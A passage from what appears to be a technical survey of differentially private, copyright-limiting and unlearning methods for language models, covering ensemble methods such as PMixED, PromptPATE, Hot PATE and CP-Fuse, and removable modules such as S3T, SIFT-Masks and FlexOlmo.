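In the main experiment, 80 copies of GPT-2 small were each trained on about 11,500 sequences of 512 tokens. The system selected each model with probability 0.03 per token, so it used 2.4 models per token on average and none for about 9% of tokens. At ε = 8, PMixed achieved about half of ordinary fine-tuning's improvement on WikiText-103. Its perplexity was about 1 point lower than DP-SGD's on that dataset and about 3 points lower on One Billion Word, a collection of news text.

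PMixED's stated ε covers the removal of an entire shard, while the DP-SGD figure covers only one training sequence. PMixED was therefore designed for a stronger guarantee, yet it still predicted text better than DP-SGD. However, its guarantee covered only 1,024 tokens, while DP-SGD's has no token limit. Extending PMixED to 8,192 tokens raised its perplexity by 1.6 points, enough to eliminate its advantage on WikiText-103.

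### Charging for what each answer reveals

PMixED counts the same privacy loss for every token, even when the private and public models agree. *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024) describes a later version, AdaPMixED, which makes two changes.

The first is a screening step. The system mixes a share of the private distributions, such as one part in 10,000, into the public distribution. It keeps only the public model's most probable tokens, adds Gaussian noise, and measures how far the result lies from the public distribution. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system uses only the public model, since the private models could have contributed very little.

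The second change is to measure the privacy loss directly. For each token, the system computes the final distribution with all the shard models, then again with each one left out in turn, and counts the largest divergence as that token's privacy loss. This calculation does not depend on the inequality that causes the gap in PMixED's proof.

Almost all the improvement comes from measuring the loss. Over 9,728 tokens of WikiText-103, PMixED used ε = 4.40 and had a perplexity of 38.07, close to that of the public model. With measured losses, ε fell to 0.96 and perplexity to 31.42. Adding the screening step lowered ε only to 0.92 and raised perplexity to 31.75.

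The table compares the three mixing methods on WikiText-103. Flemings and colleagues recommend 80 to 100 models for AdaPMixED.

| Method | Tokens answered | ε | Perplexity | Public model | DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubMix | 1,024 | 2 (Rényi, order 2) | 26.9 | 37.5 | no better than the public model |
| PMixED | 1,024 | 8 | 31.95 | 38.63 | about 33 at ε = 8 |
| AdaPMixED | 1,024 | about 0.5 | 32.35 | 40.86 | 35.09 at ε = 8 |
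| AdaPMixED | 99,840 | 5.25 | 29.99 | – | 32.53 at ε = 8 |

DP-SGD looks useless in the first row and competitive in the others partly because the researchers trained it differently. Ginart and colleagues gave it at most 10 passes over the data and acknowledged that concurrent work got much better results with very large batches. Flemings and colleagues used LoRA and, in their first paper, 20 passes. The 1,024-token results for AdaPMixED varied by about 5 points from run to run, so the figures for 99,840 tokens are better evidence of an advantage.

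The owner learns AdaPMixED's ε only after answering the queries, so cannot promise it as a limit beforehand. Like PATE's, this ε also depends on the private data, so publishing it reveals something about the text. Stopping when it reaches a set value does too. Flemings and colleagues suggest correcting for this with smooth sensitivity, but the breakdown of their reported ε includes no such correction.

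### Teachers made from prompts

An owner can also divide private examples among prompts instead of training runs. Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) showed in *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* that such prompts leak private information. From GPT-3's output probabilities, they could tell which example was in the prompt with an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing. Their defense, PromptPATE, applies the PATE procedure to prompts.

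1. The owner writes 200 prompts, each containing a different private example, and gives them all to the same model.
2. The 200 prompted copies vote on labels for up to 500 public texts, and the Confident-GNMax rule adds noise and skips texts on which they disagree.
3. Each public text with its noisy label is a candidate for a new prompt. The owner tests the candidates on the other labeled public texts and publishes the best one.

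The results below use public texts from the same source as the private ones, at δ = 10⁻⁶. The last column gives the accuracy with the best private example as the prompt, without privacy protection.

| Model and task | Instruction only | PromptPATE | ε | Unprotected prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Babbage, film reviews (SST-2) | 76.3% | 88.8% | 0.178 | 93.8% |
| GPT-3 Babbage, news topics (AG News) | 62.0% | 71.7% | 0.248 | 78.2% |
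| GPT-3 Babbage, question types (TREC) | 40.7% | 52.8% | 0.281 | 58.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage, encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) | 44.2% | 80.3% | 0.194 | 85.6% |
| GPT-3 Curie, film reviews (SST-2) | 82.0% | 92.3% | 0.147 | 95.2% |

These values of ε are far lower than those for generated text. All the teachers are the same model with slightly different prompts, so they usually agree, and the student needs only one good example instead of a training set. In one test, accuracy leveled off after about 100 public texts. The public texts could also come from a different source. When news articles replaced encyclopedia entries, accuracy on DBpedia was 74.6%.

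Duan and colleagues also used DP-SGD to train soft prompts, which are adjustable numbers placed in front of the input. These reached 92.3% on the film reviews at ε = 8, but they were tested on a different model, RoBERTa, so the result doesn't show which method is better. PromptPATE also outputs only single labels, so its low privacy loss is weak evidence about the loss from generating a paragraph, where every token needs its own vote.

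### Coordinating the votes

*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) deals with split votes. Earlier adaptations either accepted the splitting or made the teachers' answers less varied. In Hot PATE, each teacher keeps its own distribution, but all the teachers sample with the same random numbers.

1. For each token j in the vocabulary, the system draws a random number uⱼ from an exponential distribution and shares it with all the teachers.
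2. Each teacher votes for the token with the highest value of pⱼ/uⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability that this teacher gives to token j.
3. The system counts the votes and applies a private selection rule, such as PATE's noisy maximum. If no token has enough support, it returns nothing for that step.

By a standard property of the exponential distribution, each teacher still picks token j with probability pⱼ, but the teachers agree more often. If 512 teachers each assign probability 1/100 to the same 100 tokens, independent sampling gives each token about five votes, too few to stand out from the noise. With shared random numbers, all 512 choose the same token, and drawing new random numbers will probably change which token they choose. Teachers whose distributions differ by a total variation distance of d choose the same token with probability (1 − d)/(1 + d), which is 82% for d = 0.1.

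Privacy is no worse than under ordinary PATE. For any fixed set of random numbers, changing one teacher's data changes at most one vote, so the same noise and privacy proofs apply.

Coordination also separates common knowledge from secrets, which averaging cannot do. Suppose there are 500 teachers. A token that all of them give a probability of 0.01 has the same average as a token that five teachers give a probability of 1 and the rest give zero. Under coordinated voting, the first token occasionally gets nearly all the votes, while the second never gets more than five.

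Cohen and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B write new instructions with 512 teachers. Each teacher was a prompt containing ten instructions from Dolly 15K, a public dataset that stood in for sensitive text. When a token needed votes from half the teachers, many different tokens still received enough votes under coordinated voting. Under independent voting, only one did at the first position in an instruction. At a later position, none did once the requirement rose above 17% of the teachers.

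In a second test, 10,000 prompts shared 100 valid answers, and each prompt also contained a private number. Coordinated voting covered 20% of the probability mass with a threshold of 2,000 votes, while independent voting needed a threshold of 250 or less to cover as much. The threshold is a proxy for privacy, since more noise requires more votes. The main experiments include no ε, perplexity or comparison with DP-SGD, so they show an advantage over ordinary PATE but not how Hot PATE compares with the mixing methods.

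### Overlapping subsets and an average-case guarantee

The most recent method drops disjoint shards. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) uses PAC privacy, a framework that sets the noise based on how much the output varies across possible training sets rather than for the worst case.

1. The owner forms 128 overlapping subsets of the private records, with each record in exactly 64 of them, and fine-tunes one model on each. The owner then secretly picks one subset at random as the real one.
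2. For each token, the public model proposes 200 candidates, and every model votes for one of them, using shared random numbers much as in Hot PATE.
3. The system adds Gaussian noise to the real model's vote. The noise depends on how much the 128 votes differ, weighted by how likely an observer would by now consider each subset to be the real one.
4. It releases the token with the highest noisy score among those that received votes, and updates the observer's probabilities.

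When all the models agree, an observer learns nothing from the vote about which subset is real, so the system adds no noise. In a test with greedy voting, all the models agreed at 83% of positions. The guarantee limits mutual information, the average amount that the output reveals about the choice of subset, to b nats per token, or bT nats over T tokens. With b = 2⁻³² and a million tokens, the limit is 0.00023 nats. An observer guessing whether a given record was in the real subset would then be right at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

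This guarantee is weaker than differential privacy. It holds on average over the random choice of subset, and it assumes that the observer already has all 128 models and doesn't know only which one is real. It therefore limits evidence about whether a record was in the chosen half of the collection, but not about whether it was in the collection at all. Removing a record from the collection would change 64 of the 128 models, so the argument from disjoint shards no longer applies.

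The guarantee also doesn't stop the system from repeating private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced the 64 models whose subsets contained a planted phrase to reproduce it. At b = 2⁻¹⁶, the system released the phrase about half the time whether or not the real subset contained it, so the output revealed nothing about membership.

The method kept most of the benefit of the private data. With GPT-2 small and 2,048 Wikipedia articles, it predicted 42.4% of next tokens correctly under greedy decoding, compared with 38.2% for the public model and 43.9% for a model fine-tuned on all the data. Accuracy hardly changed as the privacy budget shrank by a factor of about 270 million. On disputed tokens, the noise made the choice among the voted tokens almost random, but this barely reduced accuracy because 70% of those positions had no vote for the correct token. Where the correct token did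 have votes, the majority favored it only about half the time.

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani compared their method with PMixED at settings that limited the success rate of membership guessing to 73.1% for both, which corresponds to ε = 1. They measured how much of each method's improvement over the public model remained after privacy protection.

| Tokens answered | PAC-private generation | PMixED, more generous reading of its budget | PMixED, stricter reading |
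|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98.4% | 55.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 98.1% | 19.3% | 8.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 98.0% | 3.0% | 0.9% |

PMixED's performance declines with longer outputs because it has to spread a fixed privacy budget over more tokens. At a million tokens, the public model alone answered between 85% and 98% of the queries under PMixED's best settings. The comparison is good evidence that a worst-case guarantee fixed in advance greatly reduces performance on long outputs.

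The two methods match on one attack, but this does not establish that they protect a record equally well, because PMixED is meant to hide an entire shard's presence from an observer with any prior knowledge. The small collection also limited PMixED to 32 shards, compared with 80 in its own paper, and the search chose 32 every time, which suggests that more shards would have helped. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani used their own implementation of PMixED and did not test DP-SGD or AdaPMixED, whose measured losses were designed to address this weakness.

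### Private training as the alternative

DP-SGD remains the main alternative, and by 2025 its use had expanded from fine-tuning to full pretraining. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released that September, was pretrained entirely with DP-SGD, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google judged it about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. DP-SGD still needs a separate gradient for every training example, which takes extra memory and time. In Flemings and colleagues' tests on WikiText-103, private fine-tuning took about 12 hours and ordinary fine-tuning about 8. After training, however, the owner can publish the weights and generate any amount of text with no further privacy loss. VaultGemma's guarantee also covers its pretraining data, which the ensemble methods leave unprotected.

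## Limiting the copying of protected works, 2023 to 2025

Differential privacy hides whether a record was in the training data, but the owner of a novel needs a weaker guarantee. Copyright protects the particular expression in a work but not its ideas or facts, so a model may learn from the novel as long as it does not reproduce that expression. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, formally defined this weaker requirement and showed that two models trained on separate halves of the data can meet it without added noise.

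### Near access-freeness

To prove copying in a US court, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. The definition therefore compares a model with one that had no access. For each protected work C, let safe_C be a model trained without C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and every protected work C,

Δ(p(·|x) ‖ safe_C(·|x)) ≤ k,

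where Δ measures how far p departs from the safe model. In the stricter version, Δ is the largest value of log₂(p(y|x) / safe_C(y|x)) over all outputs y, so k is a number of bits.

It follows that p(y|x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y|x) for every output. Adding this up over all the outputs similar enough to C to count as copies gives

p(copy of C | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(copy of C | x).

The bound is useful because a model that has never seen a long passage is extremely unlikely to produce it. In *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?*, Vijayavallabh (2026) found that a model trained without a set of copyrighted books, when given the preceding text, assigned a typical 50-token stretch from them a probability of about 2^−230. If k is 20 bits, the chance of an exact copy is then at most 2^−210, or about 1 in 10^63. If k is 230 bits or more, the bound reaches 1 and no longer limits copying.

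The looser version uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log ratio over the model's outputs instead of taking the largest value. The average can be much lower than the largest value. Vijayavallabh points out that a KL limit of 115 bits would still let a model reproduce that 50-token stretch about half the time.

Vyas and colleagues stress that their definition differs from differential privacy. A few leaked bits can reveal a diagnosis, but copying a chapter takes many more, so k can be far larger than any useful ε. With a limit of 20 bits, the model can be up to about a million times as likely as the safe model to produce a given output. The definition also covers only outputs, so a model whose weights contained the whole training set could satisfy it by never producing the protected text. If a user pastes a poem into the prompt and asks for it back, the model is allowed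 to return it, because the safe model would too.

Differential privacy is a stricter condition than near access-freeness. Chen, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement*, note that differential privacy implies near access-freeness when the probabilities include the randomness of training. They question the benefit of the looser definition when k ranges from tens to hundreds of bits, but they also found that private training greatly reduced accuracy.

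### Taking the smaller of two probabilities

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impractical. CP-Δ, the first algorithm from Vyas and colleagues, needs only two models.

1. The builder splits the data into two shards, with each protected work in only one of them.
2. The builder trains one model on each shard, q₁ and q₂.
3. The system gives each output y a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y|x) and q₂(y|x).

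At least one of the two models has never seen a given work, and that model serves as the safe model for it. Let Z be the sum of the smaller probabilities over all outputs. Dividing by Z makes the result add up to 1, so p(y|x) is at most q₁(y|x)/Z and at most q₂(y|x)/Z, and k is at most log₂(1/Z). The sum Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance (TV) between the models, which gives

k ≤ −log₂(1 − TV(q₁, q₂)).

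At a distance of 0.01, copying is at most 1.01 times as likely as under the safe model. This limit rises to 2 times at a distance of 0.5 and 1,000 times at 0.999. If the models share no outputs, no distribution satisfies the definition for any finite k.

The KL version uses the geometric mean √(q₁q₂) instead of the minimum. The bound becomes −2·log₂(1 − H²), where H² = 1 − Σ√(q₁q₂) is the squared Hellinger distance.

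Suppose there are two shards, each containing one protected work, and each model reproduces its own work in half of all runs. In the other half, both models draw from the same distribution q of ordinary outputs, which includes neither work. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then zero for each work and q/2 for everything else. These values sum to 0.5, so rescaling them to sum to 1 gives q, and the combined system never outputs either work. Ordinary outputs are twice as probable as they were under either model, so k is exactly 1 bit, as the formula gives. The geometric mean produces the same distribution, but its bound is 2 bits, twice the true divergence.

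### Why token-by-token combination is weaker

The theorem covers whole outputs, but applying CP-Δ to whole outputs would require adding up probabilities for every passage a language model might write, which is infeasible. In their language experiment, Vyas and colleagues therefore applied it to one token at a time, which can undo much of the protection.

Suppose q₁ has memorized a 50-token passage and gives each successive token a probability of 0.99, while q₂ was not trained on the passage but gives each token 0.3. All the alternatives together have a probability of at most 0.01 under q₁, so the minimums add up to at most 0.31, and rescaling raises the memorized token's probability to at least 0.30/0.31, or about 0.97. The system then reproduces all 50 tokens at least 19% of the time, while q₂ alone would do so about once in 10^26 runs. Each token adds roughly 1.7 bits to k, and the total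 of 84 bits nearly offsets the 87 bits of improbability that q₂ assigned to the passage.

In their language experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of models on disjoint parts of C4, a collection of web text, but did not test for copying. With 350 million parameters per model, the prediction loss fell from 3.20 for the separate models to 3.16 with the minimum of their probabilities and 3.13 with the geometric mean, so combining them slightly improved prediction. The average bound per token was 7% of the entropy of the next token with the minimum and 1.7% with the geometric mean. If the bound stayed that low throughout a passage, the chance of copying would shrink exponentially with the passage's length. But the two models disagree most on memorized text, so an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to the bound there.

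Chen and colleagues measured copying by repeating 600 training examples 40 times each and prompting the models with the first ten tokens of each. The token-by-token rule produced outputs noticeably further from the originals. In a separate test with GPT-2, however, the estimated k grew roughly in proportion to the length of the output.

### Rejecting outputs that the safe models find too unlikely

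CP-k works on complete outputs without summing over all possible ones. It draws an output from any model p, including one trained on all the data, and returns it only if its probability under p is at most 2^k times its probability under each safe model. Otherwise it draws again. If a share ν of the draws passes, each accepted output becomes 1/ν times as probable as it was under p. The full guarantee is therefore k + log₂(1/ν) bits, and an answer takes 1/ν draws on average. If half the draws pass, for example, the guarantee is k + 1 bits and an answer takes two draws on average. Chen and colleagues found that lowering the threshold did not necessarily improve the guarantee, because the system then rejected more outputs.

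Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on image generators. They added many copies of two pictures to CIFAR-10, making up about 2% of the training set, and put the two pictures in different shards. The model trained on the full dataset reproduced both. With a threshold of 500 bits, CP-k rejected 3.5% of that model's outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it accepted was a copy. The threshold was easy to choose because the copies had much higher log ratios than any other image.

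Even a factor of 2^500 can offer protection, because the paper estimates that a model that had never seen a particular picture would generate it with a probability of about 2^−7680. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 2^−7180. This calculation applies only to pixel-for-pixel copies. A person would recognize many slightly altered versions as the same picture, and their combined probability is much higher.

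### CP-Fuse

Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, kept token-by-token generation but made the rule depend on the text already written. At each step, their method, CP-Fuse, chooses the next-token distribution p* that makes the larger of these two quantities as small as possible:

KL(p* ‖ qᵢ) + log(p(text so far) / qᵢ(text so far)), for i = 1 and 2.

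The second term measures how much more probable the text so far is under the combined system than under model i. The best p* is proportional to q₁^α · q₂^β, and the system chooses the weights α and β by grid search at every token. When CP-Δ with the geometric mean is applied to single tokens, both weights are fixed at ½.

Abad and colleagues prove that this balances the two models. If the text so far is more probable under q₁, the next token either makes the two log-probabilities equal on average or comes from q₂ alone. In the 50-token example, the opening tokens of the memorized passage would quickly make the text more probable under q₁, so CP-Fuse would shift its weight to q₂.

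The experimenters fine-tuned language models with 7 billion parameters for 50 passes over only 3,000 examples per shard, to make copying as likely as possible. They then prompted the models with the beginnings of training examples. The table gives the average length of exact matches, in characters, among the worst 5% of outputs. Each range covers the two shards. The MemFree filter blocks any run of ten tokens found in the training data.

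| System | Python code | Mathematics abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the examples | 1,394–1,470 | 1,398–1,571 | 1,142–1,316 |
| Token-by-token CP-Δ | 273–285 | 163–342 | 31–37 |
| MemFree | 157–165 | 99–111 | 59–64 |
| CP-Fuse | 68–70 | 49–56 | 26–28 |
| Model trained on the other shard | 43–45 | 31–42 | 23–26 |

The last row shows how much text matches by chance or convention when a model has never seen the examples. CP-Fuse came close to that level on stories but stayed above it on code and abstracts. It shortened the matches by a factor of 20 to 48, depending on the task. The paper reports a factor of more than 25 in all cases, but its figures for Python give about 21. A plagiarism detector for code scored CP-Fuse at 0.03 and token-by-token CP-Δ at 0.99 or higher, on a scale where 1 means a full copy. Giving the system a longer opening from a memorized story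 hardly increased exact copying.

CP-Fuse did not reduce quality in these tests. It solved 47% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark, compared with 42% to 43% for the separate models, and stayed within one percentage point of them on two other benchmarks. A language-model judge rated its stories 2.17 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the better of the separate models. MemFree solved only 32% of the APPS problems, partly because it changed variable names to avoid a match. But the separate models were heavily overfitted to a few thousand examples, so these results do not show how CP-Fuse's quality would compare with that of a well-trained undivided model.

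### Verbatim copying within the definition

A small overlap between the models can make CP-Δ copy even when it works on whole outputs. Cohen (2026) proves this in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* with a training method that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright does not protect. Given the description of a children's book, the model whose shard contains the book returns its text with certainty. The other model gives the same text a tiny probability. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is zero for every other output, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 1.

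The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds, because the distance between the models is almost 1 on that prompt, which makes k very large. This means CP-Δ offers no fixed level of protection. A system could instead refuse to answer when the overlap between the models is too small, as consensus sampling does for models that may be untrustworthy.

Limiting k on every prompt is not enough either, because a user can send many prompts. In Cohen's example, the safe model returns random bits, so it cannot have copied anything. For k = 8, a second model answers the prompt "n" with eight bits of the training data, starting at position n. Random bits match any given eight-bit string with probability 2^−8, so the second model satisfies the definition on every prompt, yet a user can read out the entire training set eight bits at a time. A smaller k only slows this down. At k = 0.1, the model can return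 the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and the majority answer over 2,000 repeats of the same prompt is right more than 99.9% of the time.

Both constructions are artificial, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect works in many natural settings. However, there is some evidence that protection can fail in real image generators. In an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that Cohen reviews, a protected model given a short caption produced infringing images in 0.40% of single attempts, and keeping the best of many attempts raised this to 13.64%. With prompts optimized for the attack, the figures were 8.52% and 77.36%. The attackers fixed CP-k's acceptance rate instead of its threshold, so the original theorem does not apply directly to the system they tested.

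Long answers use up the guarantee just as many prompts do. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) replaces the shards with one safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. A stronger model can shift each next-token distribution away from the safe model's by a limited amount, and unused allowance carries over to later tokens. The method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the stronger model and the safe one. But Vijayavallabh calculates that the allowance at the recommended setting is about 866 bits over 200 tokens, while 230 bits are enough to permit a typical 50-token copy. The allowance was too large to rule out copying for any of the 758 passages tested. Actual copying began only at allowances where the guarantee no longer held, so the method can work well in practice even without a guarantee.

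Vijayavallabh also describes a guarantee that does not weaken as answers get longer. If the system draws n complete answers from the safe model and returns one of them, no answer becomes more than n times as probable as it was under the safe model. With 64 draws, k is 6 bits for an answer of any length. However, the system can never do better than the best of the safe model's answers.

### A definition based on the user's conduct

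Cohen proposes a definition that covers everything a user does with a model, across any number of prompts. A user is blameless if, for every protected work, they would have at most a probability β of producing something substantially similar when using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every blameless user has at most a probability κ of copying any protected work when using the real model.

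Differentially private training meets this definition if no two training items derive from the same protected work, a condition that Cohen calls a golden dataset. The proof gives

κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ,

where N is the number of protected works that the data draws on. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ at zero, keeping the risk below 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. (The paper's own example puts it at one in a million, which does not follow from the formula.) Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee would help only the most careful users, and nobody can check whether a user is blameless. Splitting the data without adding noise does not meet the definition in general, as the example of the children's book shows.

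Legal scholars have objected to the whole approach. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is no defense that one would have copied the work from somewhere else anyway. Cohen agrees and concludes that near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs unlikely, and is not a defense once a copy has appeared. Elkin-Koren and colleagues object that these definitions are too strict about lawful uses, such as quotation under fair use, and too lenient when a work's expression also appears in many other works.

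### Copies in more than one shard

The charge of leniency concerns CP-Δ's assumption that each protected work appears in only one training item. If a work appears in two items and the builder divides the data at random, both shards contain it half the time. With ten copies, the chance that either shard lacks the work is about 0.2%. When both shards contain the work, both models may memorize a passage from it, and taking the minimum of their probabilities then no longer suppresses that passage.

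Vyas and colleagues show that if a work appears in at most m items, m + 1 shards are enough, because at least one shard must lack the work. The system takes the minimum over all m + 1 models. But each model learns from less data, and every additional model can only reduce the overlap Z, which loosens the bound on k. If copies are assigned to 100 shards at random, it takes about 519 on average for the work to reach every shard, though in the worst case 100 copies are enough. A majority vote fails sooner, since about 69 random copies reach half the shards.

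Duplicates also weaken the other guarantees. Under differential privacy, ε is ten times as large for a record that appears ten times. Exact deletion requires retraining every shard that holds a copy, and each inserted copy counts as a separate change under a certificate against poisoning.

Vyas and colleagues cite evidence that removing exact duplicates greatly reduces memorization but does not eliminate it. Even the curated CIFAR-10 dataset contains near-duplicates, and they had to consult a published list to choose two test images that had none in the training set. Chen and colleagues consider it impossible to isolate all the web text derived from a given work, because excerpts, quotations and fan fiction are so common. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping data by content or author so that related items share a shard. The model trained on that shard may memorize the repeated text more strongly,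 but the other model is not trained on it.

A golden dataset is even harder to build, because it cannot include both an album cover and a parody of it, even under license. Cohen thinks it is feasible, though expensive, to build one with tens of thousands of items, which is enough for some fine-tuning, but hopeless to build one large enough for pretraining. As a practical rule, Cohen proposes that the model's provider pay for an infringing output if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, which experts could establish by examining the data.

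The CP-Fuse experiments divided only the fine-tuning data, so they do not cover books that the shared base models saw in pretraining. A test with short prompts may miss such books. Vijayavallabh prompted Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, with the openings of 50 protected passages. The model reproduced none of the passages when given 14 tokens, but 31 when given 150.

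## Removable modules in language models, 2024 to 2026

Like CP-Fuse, most later systems built on large language models divide only the fine-tuning data. Dividing the entire training set would protect more, but researchers who have reviewed the options consider it impractical. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call SISA-style methods "rarely practical" for modern language models. Such methods need a special training pipeline and much more storage, and they can't be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, add that answering takes more computation, because every shard model has to run each time.

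The scale of pretraining explains these judgments. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) pretrained a single 7-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 512 H100 graphics processors for three days. SISA with 20 shards would train 20 models of that size, each on a twentieth of the text, and then run all 20 to generate every token.

The usual compromise is to start from one base model and split only the data used afterwards for fine-tuning or continued pretraining (further training on large amounts of raw text). Each shard then produces a module that the owner can retrain or remove separately, but nobody can delete or outvote anything in the base model's own training data. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, assume that deletion requests never concern pretraining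 data. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, say that exact unlearning cannot apply to a pretrained starting model.

### Adapters that the owner can switch off

LoRA and similar methods train a small addition to a model's weights, called an adapter. The simplest way to use adapters for deletion is to train one on each shard and retrain it when a record in that shard must be deleted. Adapter Partition and Aggregation (APA), a 2024 method for recommendation systems built on language models, does this and then merges the adapters, so the system answers as fast as a single model. Al Mahmud and colleagues criticize APA for generalizing poorly and using a lot of memory. Kuo and colleagues point out that it uses the data to determine the shards. Removing one record can therefore change which shards the others belong in, and in the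 worst case the owner has to retrain everything.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues designed S3T (sequence-aware sharded sliced training) to avoid retraining when data is deleted, because retraining can interrupt a live service.

1. The owner divides the private data into shards and each shard into slices, as in SISA.
2. For each shard, the owner trains an adapter in the top layer of the network on slice 1 alone.
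3. The owner freezes that adapter and trains one in the next layer down on slices 1 and 2, then continues in this way through the remaining slices.
4. To delete a record from slice 3, the owner switches off the adapters from stage 3 onwards. The first two adapters never saw slice 3 and stay in use.

Deletion then needs no training, and one saved model replaces the series of versions that SISA stores. But a deletion from slice 1 disables every adapter in the shard. S3T therefore trains several copies, each with the slices in a different order. With four slices, the orders are 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the copy with the order 2-3-4-1 still has working adapters for slices 2, 3 and 4. If a record in slice 2 is deleted next, the copy with the order 3-4-1-2 still has working adapters for slices 3 and 4. The shard stops working only when every slice has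 lost a record.

With five shards of four slices each, a system trained on one slice order per shard would last for about 46 random deletions on average, and a system trained on four orders would last for about 72. In tests with this layout on small photographs, SISA without retraining had no working model left after about 40 deletion requests. Training on more orders than there are slices does not make the system last longer, but it makes a good copy more likely to survive. The main drawback is the extra training before launch, since four orders take about four times as much training as one. When the owner retrained exhausted systems, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to handle 1,000 deletions on CIFAR-10.

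S3T meets a weaker standard than the definition of exact unlearning used for SISA. No active adapter has trained on the deleted record, but the system has also lost the rest of the record's slice and often later slices. A system trained without the record from the start would still use the other data in those slices. The owner would have to retrain to match that system, and S3T postpones retraining.

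The evidence for language models covers only training quality, because the deletion tests all used image models. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on a set of instructions and answers. Training on one slice of the data at a time gave about the same results as ordinary fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 13B scored 51.6% when trained in slices and 51.8% with ordinary fine-tuning.

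### Merging the weights of 2,500 models

With adapters, the owner still has to store many modules. Merging combines fine-tuned models into one by adding or averaging the changes that fine-tuning made to their weights. To delete one user's data, the owner subtracts that user's change from the merged model, which leaves the merge of all the other models, apart from rounding error.

When separately fine-tuned models are merged, their changes interfere with one another. Kuo and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. After plain merging, the combined model did no better than the base model. Earlier methods repaired such damage with masks that select the merged weights important to each task. But those masks depend on the merged model, so after every deletion the owner has to rebuild all of them, which means retraining every remaining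 model.

SIFT-Masks, the method of Kuo and colleagues, makes each mask independent of the other users' data.

1. Before training, the owner draws a random sign, plus or minus, for every weight.
2. The owner fine-tunes a copy of the base model on each user's data. After each training step, any weight that has moved against its sign returns to its original value.
3. The owner merges the changes, discards the separate copies and keeps a mask for each user. The mask uses one bit per weight to record whether that weight changed.
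4. When a user sends a query, the system applies only the merged changes that the user's mask selects.

To delete a user, the owner repeats that user's fine-tuning, subtracts the resulting change from the merged model and discards the mask. The owner must still have the user's data, and the repeat must reproduce the original weights exactly, which requires the same random seeds, software and hardware. The owner must therefore train on the user's data once more before fulfilling an erasure request.

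With 500 users and 20 training steps per user, the first deletion takes 20 steps under SIFT-Masks and 9,980 under methods that rebuild every mask. The gap narrows as users leave. Deleting all 500 users one at a time takes about 500 rounds of fine-tuning under SIFT-Masks, compared with about 125,000 if every remaining model must be retrained each time. The paper's figure of up to 250 times less compute comes from this comparison.

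The largest test merged 2,500 models, each for a different Reddit user. The task was to predict which of 20 Reddit forums a comment came from. The models were fine-tuned with LoRA from a base model with 700 million parameters.

| System | Accuracy | Storage beyond the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 separate adapters | 86% | 95 GB |
| Plain merging | 59% | 0.04 GB |
| One adapter trained on all users | 74% | 0.04 GB |
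| TALL-masks (an earlier masking method) | 73% | 3.01 GB |
| SIFT-Masks | 82% | 3.01 GB |

SIFT-Masks was more accurate than the single adapter trained on everyone's data, but it also had more information. It uses the asker's identity to choose a mask, and people tend to post in the same few forums. On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, where the right label depends less on the author, training on all the data together worked better. In a test with 500 Reddit users, switching to a base model a tenth of the size reduced accuracy from 78% to 29%, so much of the system's ability comes from the base model, whose training data nobody can delete.

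### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, divides its training data by owner. It is meant for organizations, such as hospitals and banks, that may want to contribute to a language model but cannot hand over their text.

Each layer of an ordinary language model contains an attention block, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts has several feed-forward networks side by side in each layer. These are the experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. (An expert in this sense is part of a model and can't produce text by itself.)

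1. The builder trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each data owner adds a copy of the public model's feed-forward networks and trains that copy on 50 billion tokens of private text, with the original networks and the attention blocks frozen. The owner also trains a router vector, which represents the kind of text the new expert handles.
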